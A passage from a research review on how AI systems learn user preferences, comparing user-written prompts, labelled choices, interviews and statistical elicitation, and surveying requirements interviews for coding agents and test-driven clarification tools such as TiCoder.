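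### What prompt writers leave out

The participant whose prompt required ".com or co.uk" later accepted a .edu address. They had presumably listed the two familiar endings that came to mind, without meaning to exclude universities. The predictor couldn't infer this from the prompt, which stated a rule that .edu breaks.

Prompt writers rated their own coverage lower after seeing the test cases, which suggests that such gaps were common. Part of the drop may come from the wording of the questions, since the earlier one was about the participant's preferences in general and the later one was about the issues in these particular cases. But the wording can't explain why the rating fell by 1.4 points for articles and only 0.6 for bread, the domain where prompts did about as well as interviews.

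People can also be wrong about their own preferences, which is harder to correct than an omission. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, a 2026 study of email drafting, participants believed that urgency determined when they wanted an AI to write an email for them, but their choices depended mainly on how much effort the email would take. Someone with this belief would write a misleading prompt, and would also mislead an interviewer that asked what mattered to them. Concrete cases are more likely to expose the error, because the person has to make a choice instead of explaining one.

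*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found no benefit from using people's descriptions of themselves to predict which AI responses they would rank higher. Adding the descriptions changed accuracy by −0.03 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.05. This estimate is precise, but it tests only a crude use of the text, which entered the prediction as a similarity score. A language model that read the descriptions might have extracted more useful information from them.

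### Choices against prompts

Nobody appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026. The follow-up closest in name, *TO-GATE* (2025), trained a model to ask better questions but tested it on conversations that GPT-4 generated. *TO-GATE* acknowledges that real people might respond differently. More recent experiments with people each cover part of the original comparison.

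*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared labelled examples with prompts, but did not include an interview. In the study, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure payment or a gamble for a larger one. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose for them, while they could still see their own choices. Finally, they chose from 13 new, similar pairs. Their bonus could depend on the AI's choices, so they had a reason to write the prompt carefully.

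Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 65% of the new choices with no information about the person, 71% from the prompt and 74% from the 13 earlier choices. Two earlier choices from the more difficult or revealing pairs were enough to match the prompt. Two easy choices, where most people would pick the same lottery, raised accuracy only to 68%. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4, so user-written prompts still have the shortcomings they had with 2023 models.

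Ellis and Huang then had Claude write a description of each person from the same 13 choices. Predictions based on these descriptions were right 73% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from using the choices themselves. A text can therefore hold nearly all the useful information in the choices, but the participants' own prompts didn't. Those prompts averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 and mentioned expected value far more often. This is encouraging for interviews, which also try to get a fuller text from the user, but nobody interviewed these participants to test this.

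People with the least consistent preferences had the most trouble describing them. Some pairs tested for a well-known inconsistency, in which someone prefers a sure payment to a gamble but switches to the riskier option when the chances of winning are reduced by the same proportion for both. Among people who showed no such reversals, prompts did about as well as choices. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for prompts and 2.6 points for choices. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one method worked better for a person, they picked it 56% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance.

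An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people without programming experience to build personal filters for YouTube comments on political topics. Each person had 15 minutes with each of three systems, one based on labelled examples, one on keyword rules and one on prompts for a language model. Each filter was then tested on 100 comments that the person had labelled beforehand.

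Recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter removes, was 0.205 higher with the prompts than with the labelled examples. F1, which combines recall with the share of removals that were correct, was 0.141 higher. Accuracy was practically the same, because most comments were harmless and a filter that removes very little still gets those right.

Two differences between the studies probably explain most of the disagreement. The first is how they used the examples. Ellis and Huang's model read both the choices and the prompts, and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. In Wang and colleagues' study, the labels trained a conventional classifier, which had to learn about insults and threats from a few dozen comments, while the language model had already learned about them. The second difference is the subject. "Remove hate speech" is easy to write and covers thousands of comments,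 but few people can put their attitude to risk into words. Wang and colleagues' participants also found prompts easiest when they knew in general terms what they wanted, and labelling easiest when they could recognise it only in specific comments.

The same study also helps assess the objection that Li and colleagues' prompt writers could not revise their prompts. Wang and colleagues' participants could see their filter's mistakes and rewrite the prompt for the full 15 minutes. On average, they reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes and improved little after that. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of refining existing ones, because refining took more thought. Some gave up on describing a distinction and pasted example comments into the prompt. Allowing revision would probably have made Li and colleagues' baseline stronger, but much of the improvement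 seems to come early.

### Interviews with newer models

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest recent comparison between an interview and a text that people wrote themselves. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their life stories and views on society. The participants also wrote a brief paragraph about their background and personality. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's latest version) then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

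| What the predictor used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, so no method could be expected to predict their answers much more accurately than that. The paragraph barely improved on guessing the most common answer, while the interview closed about half of the gap between that baseline's accuracy and 79.5%.

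This comparison was very uneven, though. The interview took two hours, and nobody had asked the participants to cover the survey's subjects in their paragraph, whereas Li and colleagues' prompt writers knew exactly what the model had to predict. Length alone doesn't explain the whole difference in usefulness, since the interview still gave 67.1% after Park and colleagues randomly removed four fifths of each transcript. But the remaining text, about 1,300 words on average, was still much longer than a paragraph.

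The survey answers are this study's closest equivalent to labelled examples, and they did as well as the interview. Park and colleagues had removed the questions the model was to predict, and others that overlapped with them, so it wasn't copying answers. Interviews were better for predicting answers about work, religion and well-being, while survey answers were better for attitudes, perhaps because the other survey questions measured attitudes. Using both added about three points to what either achieved alone. This suggests that an interview should mix conversation with concrete items to judge.

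None of this information helped the model predict behaviour in economic games, where participants divided or invested real money. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with the paragraph and 0.28 with the interview, and predicting the average choice for each game also gave 0.28. In Ellis and Huang's lotteries, which also involved real money, the model did learn from people's earlier choices, but those were almost exactly the same kind of choice as the ones it had to predict.

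It is also unclear how much of an interview's benefit comes from adapting the questions to the answers. In a preregistered study of 317 consumers, *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that adaptive interviews predicted people's reactions to advertisements no better than a fixed list of questions, though both predicted them better than demographic information did. Li and colleagues did not compare their interviews with a fixed questionnaire, so their participants may have benefited simply from being asked about things they would otherwise have forgotten.

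The fairest recent comparison of questions and prompts is *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026), in which 128 people had up to 15 minutes to create an image of their own design, such as a logo or a dream interior. Half wrote prompts, and could revise them and generate new images as often as they liked. The other half started with a short prompt and then answered questions by choosing between sample images, and the system wrote the full prompt for them.

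People who answered questions rated the match between their intentions and the result at 21.84 out of 28, the sum of four seven-point scales. This was 19.8% higher than the 18.23 from people who wrote prompts. Both groups had the same time limit and unlimited redrafts. However, these ratings measure people's satisfaction with an image they had helped to make, not how well the system predicted judgments it hadn't seen.

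The system also found out what people wanted and phrased it in a way that suits an image generator. Wen and colleagues have some evidence that the phrasing mattered. Among the people who wrote their own prompts, those who used image generators at least weekly gave an average rating of 19.73, and the rest gave 17.56. Among those who answered questions, experience made no difference, and both groups averaged about 21.8. The gap between the prompt writers narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, the questions partly made up for a lack of practice at writing prompts, which is a different skill from knowing what one wants.

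## Which kinds of question elicit the most?

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average, and it carries that much only when the model considers both answers equally likely. If the model is already 90% confident of the answer, the average falls to about 0.47 bits. The likely answer carries log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits and the unlikely one carries log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47.

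An answer in the user's own words can carry more information than a yes or no. If the tennis reader was equally likely to name any of 32 hobbies, their answer provides five bits, and an interviewer would need at least five yes-or-no questions to learn the same thing. The questions in Li and colleagues' test had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, so one reader's answers about all 16 articles contain at most about 12 bits. An interviewer might need a dozen perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions to learn that much.

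However, five bits of information about someone's hobbies help predict which articles they want to read only to the extent that hobbies are related to their reading preferences and the predictor can infer the connection.

### Unpredictable answers can still be uninformative

The same caution applies to yes-or-no questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's information gain as the uncertainty about its answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the model already knew what it was trying to find out. In its example, the model has to identify a famous man. Whether he is European is hard to predict (0.97 bits), but the answer would be nearly certain if the model knew who he was (0.17 bits), so the question gains 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as hard to predict (0.89 bits), but knowing that he is Barack Obama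 would hardly help, so 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain and the question gains only 0.01. Asking the tennis reader whether they slept well last night would gain little for the same reason.

To apply the formula, Choudhury and colleagues have a language model list candidates that fit the answers so far and propose several questions. The model estimates the answer to each question for each candidate, and the program asks the question with the highest gain. In games of Twenty Questions about animals, GPT-4o found the right animal 93% of the time with this method, compared with 45% when the researchers simply prompted it for an informative question. When GPT-4o chose among the proposed questions without the calculation, it succeeded 70% of the time. Across all the models and categories, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simple prompting.

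The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably choose questions better without help. Li and colleagues used simple prompting with an older model, so each form of question can probably achieve more than it did in their interviews.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested the method on film tastes, asking each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions. Its recommendations were rated higher than those from simple prompting, but choosing the question with the least predictable answer brought no improvement. Simulated users seem a reasonable substitute for people in this kind of task. In Li and colleagues' experiments, methods that worked better on simulated users generally worked better on people too when the questions were about articles or emails, but not when they were about the ethics of stealing bread.

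Like Dong and colleagues, Choudhury and colleagues used only closed questions. Their calculation can therefore find the best multiple-choice question, but determining whether an open-ended question would have been better requires an experiment.

### Different forms suit different domains

Li and colleagues tested edge-case, yes-or-no and open-ended questions, and none of the three was best on every task. The best form differed between the tasks about articles and email addresses, and none significantly beat user-written prompts on the ethics of stealing bread.

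For articles, open-ended questions worked best. Readers can be interested in almost anything, and an open-ended question lets them name an interest the model wouldn't have asked about.

For email addresses, edge cases were the only type of question that did significantly better than having no information about the participant. GPT-4 could already apply the usual rules, so it mainly needed to learn where a participant's intuitions differed from them, and people can apply such intuitions more easily than state them. When GPT-4 asked one participant which special characters an address could contain, the reply was "A dot separating name", which doesn't settle whether plus signs or underscores are allowed. Another participant, who judged concrete addresses, rejected one with a plus sign and accepted one with an underscore and a hyphen.

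Participants also rated how far the interview had raised points they hadn't considered, and these ratings were higher for bread and emails than for articles. The questions about articles apparently mostly let people report what they already knew about themselves, which open-ended questions do well. People are less likely to know in advance what they think about plus signs in email addresses, so it makes sense to show them an example.

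This ranking is tentative. Li and colleagues compared each form of question with prompts and labelled examples, but not with the other two forms. Only 19 or 20 people used each form for emails, so the results for yes-or-no and open-ended questions could have missed significance by chance. The ranking also changes with the predictor. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 and was given the same transcripts, open-ended questions fell behind for emails.

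### The best question depends on the predictor

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, studied this dependence more directly. Their system, OPEN, divides the interview between GPT-4 and a statistical model:

1. GPT-4 names ten features that could matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
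2. The statistical model generates a large set of imaginary readers, each with a positive or negative weight for every feature. The weights average zero at first, and vary most for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. The program considers pairwise comparisons between two imaginary articles that have two features each, and selects the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question and writes a sample article for each option.
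5. After the user chooses, the program gives more influence to the imaginary readers who would probably have made the same choice, and generates a new set that resembles them.

There are 45 ways to choose two features out of ten, and therefore 990 possible comparisons, few enough for a computer to check them all. An imaginary reader's score for an article is the sum of the weights of its features, and the probability that this reader prefers article A to article B is

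1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For example, an imaginary reader might give sport a weight of 2, science a weight of 1 and everything else 0. If option A is about sport and food and option B is about science and politics, their scores are 2 and 1, so this reader would have a 73% chance of choosing A. If the real user chooses A, this imaginary reader then counts for more relative to one who would probably have chosen B.

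To make a prediction, GPT-4 rates each real article on the ten features, and the statistical model applies its learned weights to those ratings. GPT-4 can also predict the user's choices directly from the transcript, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Handa and colleagues compared six combinations of questions and predictor, with 39 to 48 people per combination. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the New York Times. As in Li and colleagues' study, the score rewarded early improvement.

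When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions far outperformed pairwise ones, whether GPT-4 or the statistical model had selected the pairs. But OPEN's pairwise questions did best of all when the statistical model also made the predictions. The answers to them therefore contained useful information that GPT-4 had failed to extract, so the first result alone doesn't show that pairwise comparisons are a poor way to learn about people.

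GPT-4's difficulty is understandable, because each choice between two options gives at most one bit of information about four features at once. The predictor has to combine many such choices to learn how much the user cares about science. This is simple arithmetic for a statistical model but awkward for a language model reading a transcript. An answer such as "I play tennis and read a lot about it" needs no arithmetic, but the statistical model cannot use it. Handa and colleagues therefore could not test open-ended questions with their best predictor, and they leave that test to future work.

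The score measures how much each predictor improves on its own accuracy before the first answer. The statistical model starts with weights around zero, so it has almost no basis for a prediction, whereas GPT-4 may already guess which articles are popular. A predictor that starts lower has more room to improve, so the highest score doesn't necessarily mean the highest final accuracy.

More recent evidence still favours the statistical approach for learning from choices. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) used seven datasets of real people's choices of things such as trains, cars, beers and credit cards. A statistical model with a starting estimate from a language model was up to 18 percentage points more accurate than the same language model predicting from the choices in its prompt, and never significantly less accurate. However, the language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small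 open-weight model, with its reasoning turned off. Claude Opus 4.5 made good use of 13 earlier choices in Ellis and Huang's lotteries, so a stronger model may need less help.

### Wording, and what people say matters to them

Handa and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's wording was necessary. In one condition, participants saw each option as a bare list of which features were present and had to decode it with a key. The predictions became much worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". The statistical model selected the comparisons the same way in both conditions, so a question that is informative in theory can be useless if people can't understand it.

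Handa and colleagues tested a more direct approach by asking participants to rank the ten features by importance. They converted the rankings into weights, first with equal steps between ranks and then with exponential ones. Neither version predicted the participants' choices well, and the weights that OPEN had learned from comparisons predicted them better.

The test put the participants at some disadvantage, because a ranking doesn't record how much more the first feature matters than the second. OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers kept only the order of its weights. A ranking also doesn't show whether a feature attracts or repels someone, and a reader might rank politics highly because they want to avoid it. Still, the result fits the email-drafting study, in which people believed that urgency determined their choices when effort mostly did. Asking people to weigh features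 in the abstract seems to be one of the less reliable uses of an open-ended question. Asking what they do or read is safer, because they only have to report facts.

### Open questions in a guessing game

The largest measured advantage for open-ended questions comes from *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), in which one language model tried to identify an everyday object by questioning another that knew what it was. The model had up to 50 turns for each of 858 objects. The table shows how often three models succeeded when they could ask anything, and when they could ask only open-ended questions, apart from directly guessing the object.

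| Model | Free choice of question | Open-ended only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 39.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 74.1% | 87.3% |

Llama did slightly worse, at 32.1%, when it could ask only yes-or-no questions. The difference from free choice was small because only 5.9% of Llama's questions were open-ended when it could choose. When it had to ask open-ended questions, it also needed just 8.3 questions on average in the games it won, compared with 23.3 before. The answer to "What material is it made of?" is useful whatever the object is, but the answer to "Is it metal?" is useful mainly when it is yes.

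Much of the benefit of open-ended questions probably comes from preventing the model from asking a series of near-identical questions. Llama tended to do this, asking, for example, whether the object came from Ohio, then New York, then Germany. When Hutson and colleagues merely prohibited two questions of the same type in a row, its success rate rose to 80.0%. A model that chose its yes-or-no questions well would therefore probably gain less from open-ended ones.

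The subject of the questions also mattered. Llama succeeded in 35.8% of games when, apart from direct guesses, it could ask only about attributes such as size, shape and material, but in 18.4% when it could ask only about location. An object has many attributes but usually only one or two informative locations. Similarly, an interviewer will probably run out of useful questions sooner when asking where a reader gets their news than when asking about topics.

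The object-guessing game favours open-ended questions more than learning a preference does. The object has stable properties and one correct name ends the search, whereas a reader's taste consists of many loosely related facts, some of which may not be settled until the reader sees an article. The model that answered the questions also had complete information about the object, while a reader may get bored or forget to mention something.

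Real people's answers can be very short. In a study in *ProCompNav* (2026), 20 people helped a robot identify an object, and 89.1% of their Korean answers to open-ended questions had three words or fewer. Simulated users' answers were far longer. An open-ended answer also took a median of 9.25 seconds, compared with 2.69 for a yes or no, so it would have to give more than three times as much information to be worth the extra time. A three-word answer such as "small red suitcase" can give that much, although some short answers, such as "I don't know", tell the robot nothing about the object.

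### Descriptions or favourite films?

Someone who wants film recommendations can describe their taste or name films they like. Traditional recommender systems need the names, because they find patterns in which films the same people enjoy. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) collected both from 153 people, who each wrote a short description of the films they liked, named five of them, and later rated 40 films chosen partly at random and partly by two recommender systems.

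The researchers then had PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters, rank the films for each person, with examples from three other people in its prompt. They scored the top ten places of each ranking on a scale where 1 is the ideal order. The table gives the average scores for films the person hadn't seen, the kind a recommender is meant to suggest. The margin of error on each score is about 0.04.

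| Basis of the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.511 |
| Popularity | 0.534 |
| Description, read by PaLM | 0.571 |
| Five liked films, read by PaLM | 0.572 |
| Description and films, read by PaLM | 0.570 |
| Five liked films, best traditional system | 0.577 |

Descriptions and film titles did equally well, but people took a median of 67 seconds to describe what they liked, compared with 174 seconds to name five films. On this evidence, a description is the better choice for a system that knows nothing about its user.

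The tie may reflect how little either kind of information helped. Both were only slightly better than ranking films by popularity, a difference within the margin of error. Many of the descriptions were also vague. One person wrote that they liked comedies because comedies made them happy, which doesn't help a recommender choose between two comedies. An interviewer could have asked which comedies they liked, but these participants wrote their descriptions without one. A follow-up question might therefore have improved the descriptions more than it would have improved the lists of titles.

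Combining the two didn't help either, nor did adding what people disliked. Sanner and colleagues also had participants write a second description while looking at the five films they had named. It took more than twice as long as the first and led to equally good recommendations. This is a little surprising, since concrete examples helped people notice omissions in Li and colleagues' study. But participants had thought of the films themselves, so the films were unlikely to reveal anything new. An edge case from a model, or an article from someone else's test, is more likely to be something the person hadn't thought of.

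Sanner and colleagues' result also conflicts with Ellis and Huang's, in which earlier choices worked better than prompts. Besides the similarity between the old and new lotteries, another difference is that lottery players had chosen between two options, so their choices showed what they rejected as well as what they preferred. PaLM was also much worse at interpreting text than Claude Opus 4.5, so it may have missed patterns in the titles that a current model would find.

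### Starting with a conversation

Park and colleagues' findings support combining conversation with concrete choices. One way to do this is to hold a short interview first and use the results as a starting point for pairwise comparisons. The interview can cover many topics quickly, and the comparisons can then establish how much each feature matters.

Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, tested interactive preference elicitation with property listings from Madrid. A language model interviewed a simulated home-seeker and extracted limits, such as the highest acceptable rent, and which of 12 features mattered most. The program used this information to answer five comparisons on the home-seeker's behalf. It then selected 25 more for the home-seeker to answer, updating a statistical model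 after each one.

The researchers compared three starting points. In the first, the language model assigned a numerical weight to every feature. In the second, it only ranked the features, and the program drew weights at random, with larger weights more likely for higher-ranked features. The third was a fixed set of weights that the researchers wrote by hand and used for every user. The table shows how often the system, after all 30 comparisons, correctly predicted which of two properties the user would prefer.

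| Starting point | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Weights stated by the language model | 48.8% |
| Fixed weights | 60.5% |
| Weights drawn from the model's ranking | 61.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. With the weights stated by the model, the system did no better than chance, even after 25 answers from the user. Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute this to the system starting with too much confidence in the wrong weights, which it never corrected. The 25% improvement in accuracy reported in the abstract matches the ranking's lead over the stated weights. Its lead over the fixed weights was under one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

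Even that small lead may not come from what the interview revealed about the features. The program drew each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, so the ranking determined how large a weight was likely to be but not whether it was positive or negative. A user who cared most about low rent could start with a strong preference for high rent. The difference could instead come from the limits on rent, size and so on that the interview also supplied. These narrowed the range of properties in the comparisons, while the runs with fixed weights used much wider limits.

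The fixed weights had an advantage because they favoured low prices, as did nearly all of the simulated users. Eichelbeck and colleagues expect the fixed weights to do worse with more varied users. Testing that would require real home-seekers, who would also be less consistent than a language model playing one of four roles.

Arcanjo and colleagues had more success with numbers that came directly from a language model, which they tested on real people's choices. Their system gives the model a description of the choice and some facts about the person, such as their age, income or reason for travelling, without interviewing them. The model then estimates trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. The system converts these estimates into weights and adjusts the weights as it observes choices.

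Before the first choice, these weights made predictions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than starting with no information about the trade-offs. The 40-point gain overstates the benefit because it comes from data on London journeys, where the uninformed version did worse than picking one of the four means of transport at random. The gains on US car purchases (19 points) and bank cards (12 points) are fairer measures.

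The main difference from the housing study is probably how firmly each system relied on the model's estimates. Arcanjo and colleagues put the same wide margin around every weight, so a few real choices could override a bad estimate. They also tried the language model's own plausible ranges, but had to widen them about 16-fold before the system learned as quickly as it did with the uniform margin. This suggests that a language model's estimates of a user's preferences can be a useful starting point even when its ranges are far too narrow.

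Most of the benefit came from the model's general knowledge of the task. Adding facts about the individual raised initial accuracy on three of the seven datasets and lowered it on the other four. An interview could collect facts more relevant than age and income, but they would help only if collected before the comparisons made them redundant. On three of the datasets, the uninformed version caught up in accuracy after observing a single choice.

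## How does elicitation work when the model must produce something, such as a program?

Suppose the owner of a hair salon wants software to manage appointments. Building it involves hundreds of small decisions, such as what happens when a customer cancels an hour beforehand. The owner has firm views on some of these, would form a view on others if asked, and doesn't care about the rest. In the GATE experiments, researchers could check a predictor against a reader's verdicts on 16 articles, but no short list of yes-or-no judgements would cover a booking system. Researchers therefore measure success less directly, by counting how many items on a prepared list of requirements the interviewer brought up, running tests on the finished program, or asking users how well the result matches what they had in mind.

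Some requirements are also tacit, so the owner can't easily put them into words. The model can help by showing the owner a draft. An owner who would never think to request a separate column for each stylist may notice at once that the draft calendar lacks one.

### Requirements interviews

In the simplest approach, the model interviews the owner before it builds anything. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) tried this in *LLMREI* with GPT-4o and two prompts. The three-sentence short prompt tells the model to act as an interviewer, "bombard" the person with questions, and ask only one at a time, or two on the same topic. The long prompt adds a five-step guide based on research into human interviews.

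Korn and colleagues compared a short and a long prompt for a model interviewer in 33 interviews. Participants, mostly computer science students, read a description of a salon or a ski resort and then played its owner. The model did better with the short prompt, fully eliciting 60.9% of the requirements on the researchers' list and partly eliciting another 12.8%. About 60% of its questions with that prompt built on the participant's answers or introduced a new idea, compared with 43% with the long prompt. However, with the short prompt it also proposed features, such as a loyalty programme, which sometimes steered the conversation. Reviewers found about as many interviewing mistakes in the model's interviews as in 18 earlier interviews by trained students, but the researchers didn't compare how many requirements the model and the students elicited.

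This was easier than a real interview. The participants had just read the requirements, so they didn't have to put tacit knowledge into words or work out what they wanted.

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test with 101 websites. Each interview starts from a brief request, such as one for a site that searches stocks and generates reports. A simulated user has a list of unstated requirements about interaction, content and visual style, and reveals one when a question touches on it. Seven models from 2025 and early 2026 acted as interviewers and could ask up to 20 questions in free-form chat. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, elicited 32% of the unstated requirements, and the others elicited between 8% and 19%. GPT-5.2 elicited only 13%, despite using almost all of its 20 questions. The models tended to ask their useful questions late, and they elicited almost nothing about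 visual style.

The simulated user agreed fairly well with people about when to reveal a requirement. But those people were apparently the role-playing students from Korn and colleagues' study, since the comparison used the same numbers of interviews, 15 about a salon and 18 about a ski resort.

The same team then built OntoAgent, described in *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). They argue that free-form chat produces generic early questions because the model has no plan, whereas an experienced analyst works through a mental checklist. OntoAgent's checklist is an "experience ontology", a tree with three levels. Experts chose the top level: interaction, content and style. The second level contains functions such as search, and the third contains details to settle, such as how users can filter the results. A language model builds these two lower levels from written descriptions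 of other websites, not from interviews or users' experiences.

The interview then goes as follows:

1. Before the first question, the model scores the branches of the tree by their relevance to the user's request.
2. Before each question, it reranks the unsettled details in light of the conversation so far.
3. It writes a question about the detail at the top of the ranking.
4. It reads the answer and marks the detail as wanted or unwanted. If the user doesn't want a login, it removes all the other questions about logins.
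5. After several unwanted details under one main branch, it asks whether anything else there matters. If not, it drops the whole branch.

The table shows the share of unstated requirements that each interviewer elicited on the 101 websites, when OntoAgent ran on GPT-5.1. The mistake-guided prompt, from another 2025 study, gives the model a common interviewing mistake to avoid when it writes a follow-up question.

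| Interviewer | All | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form chat | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| LLMREI, long prompt | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% |
| LLMREI, short prompt | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| Mistake-guided prompt | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

OntoAgent also asked the useful questions sooner. The tree alone raised the share from 13% to 41%, and the ranking and pruning steps produced the rest of the increase.

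But much of the weakness of free-form chat seems to come from the prompt, since LLMREI's three sentences tripled the share. OntoAgent's advantage over the mistake-guided prompt is almost entirely in style. The experts made style one of the tree's three top branches, and the benchmark sorts its requirements into the same three categories. A sentence telling the other interviewers to ask about style might have closed much of the gap, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this. Their result is good evidence that models fail to cover some subjects unless prompted, but weaker evidence that the prompting has to come from an ontology.

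Six students also played the salon or resort owner with four of the interviewers. They rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the mistake-guided prompt. This difference is in the same direction as the earlier results, but six people are too few to estimate its size.

### Coding agents that ask before they plan

Anthropic and Google have built short interviews into their coding agents, programs that let a language model read and edit a whole codebase. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can call a tool that asks the user multiple-choice questions when a task has several valid approaches. Claude uses it most often in "plan mode", where it explores the code and asks questions before proposing a plan. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that the agent stops working until the user answers, and that this was the third design the company tried.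 The company doubts that it is the final one. Google's Gemini CLI has a similar mode, described by Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, in which the agent can't modify the project's code and asks about the user's goals before proposing a strategy.

These pages describe features but don't measure whether the questions lead to better programs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. It adapts 100 jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, that each originally paid at least $4,000. The coding agent receives an incomplete request, can question a simulated client without limit, and then builds the software without further contact. A job counts as complete only if the software passes every acceptance test. The table shows how many jobs two of the models completed with different amounts of information.

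| Information | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Request and interview | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after an interview.

Asking questions clearly helps, but these figures probably exaggerate how much it would help a real client. The incomplete requests left out technical details such as the format of the program's output, and a program that gets these wrong fails the tests even if it does what the client wanted. The simulated client also knew every requirement, and a second model checked its replies for accuracy before the agent saw them. A real client, such as a salon owner, would sometimes forget things or change their mind.

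Even with such a reliable client, the interview closed only 62% of the gap between no information and complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash, partly because the agents didn't ask about everything. They also misunderstood some of the client's answers. When Li, Wang and colleagues quizzed the agents on requirements that the client had fully explained during the interview, the agents got between 2.8% and 6.4% of the questions wrong, depending on the model.

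In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came later, possibly once the client had seen some work.

### Asking which result is right

The user and the model can also both overlook an ambiguity. Someone who asks for a program to "remove duplicates from a list" may not have thought about the order of the result, and the model may not ask about it. But if the model writes several programs from the same request and they behave differently, the differences show what the request did not specify.

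Suppose the model writes four programs. The table shows what each returns for three inputs.

| Program | [1, 1, 2] | [3, 1, 3] | [2, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keeps the first copy | [1, 2] | [3, 1] | [2, 1] |
| B: also keeps the first copy, with different code | [1, 2] | [3, 1] | [2, 1] |
| C: keeps the last copy | [1, 2] | [1, 3] | [2, 1] |
| D: sorts the result | [1, 2] | [1, 3] | [1, 2] |

All four programs return the same output for [1, 1, 2], so there is no point asking about it. For [3, 1, 3], A and B return [3, 1] but C and D do not, so the system asks whether the result should be [3, 1]. If the user says yes, it discards C and D. If the user says no, it discards A and B, then asks about [2, 1] to find out whether the user wants to keep the last copy or sort the list.

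TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, works this way. It first appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, later tested it with people. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes a set of programs, and a set of tests that each pair an input with a proposed output.
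2. The system runs every program on every test.
3. It scores each test by dividing the smaller of the two groups, the programs that pass and those that fail, by the larger. In the example, "[3, 1, 3] gives [3, 1]" scores 2/2 = 1, "[2, 1] gives [2, 1]" scores 1/3, and "[1, 1, 2] gives [1, 2]" scores 0.
4. It asks the user whether the test with the highest score is right, and discards the programs that contradict the answer. The user can also reply that the test makes no sense, in which case it discards nothing.
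5. It repeats the last two steps up to a set limit, then returns the remaining programs and the tests that the user approved.

An even split is best because the system can then discard half the programs whatever the answer. In a second version, the user types the correct output instead of judging a proposed one. This can eliminate more programs at once, since a "no" to [3, 1] eliminates only the programs that output [3, 1].

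Fakhoury and colleagues recruited 15 programmers, nine of whom were academics, although *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the group professional developers. Each programmer completed three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Each task was to find the correct program among five suggestions, four of which contained bugs from GPT-3.5. One assistant only displayed the suggestions, while the other two first asked about two tests.

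| | No questions | Judge a proposed output | Type the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Mental demand (0–20) | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

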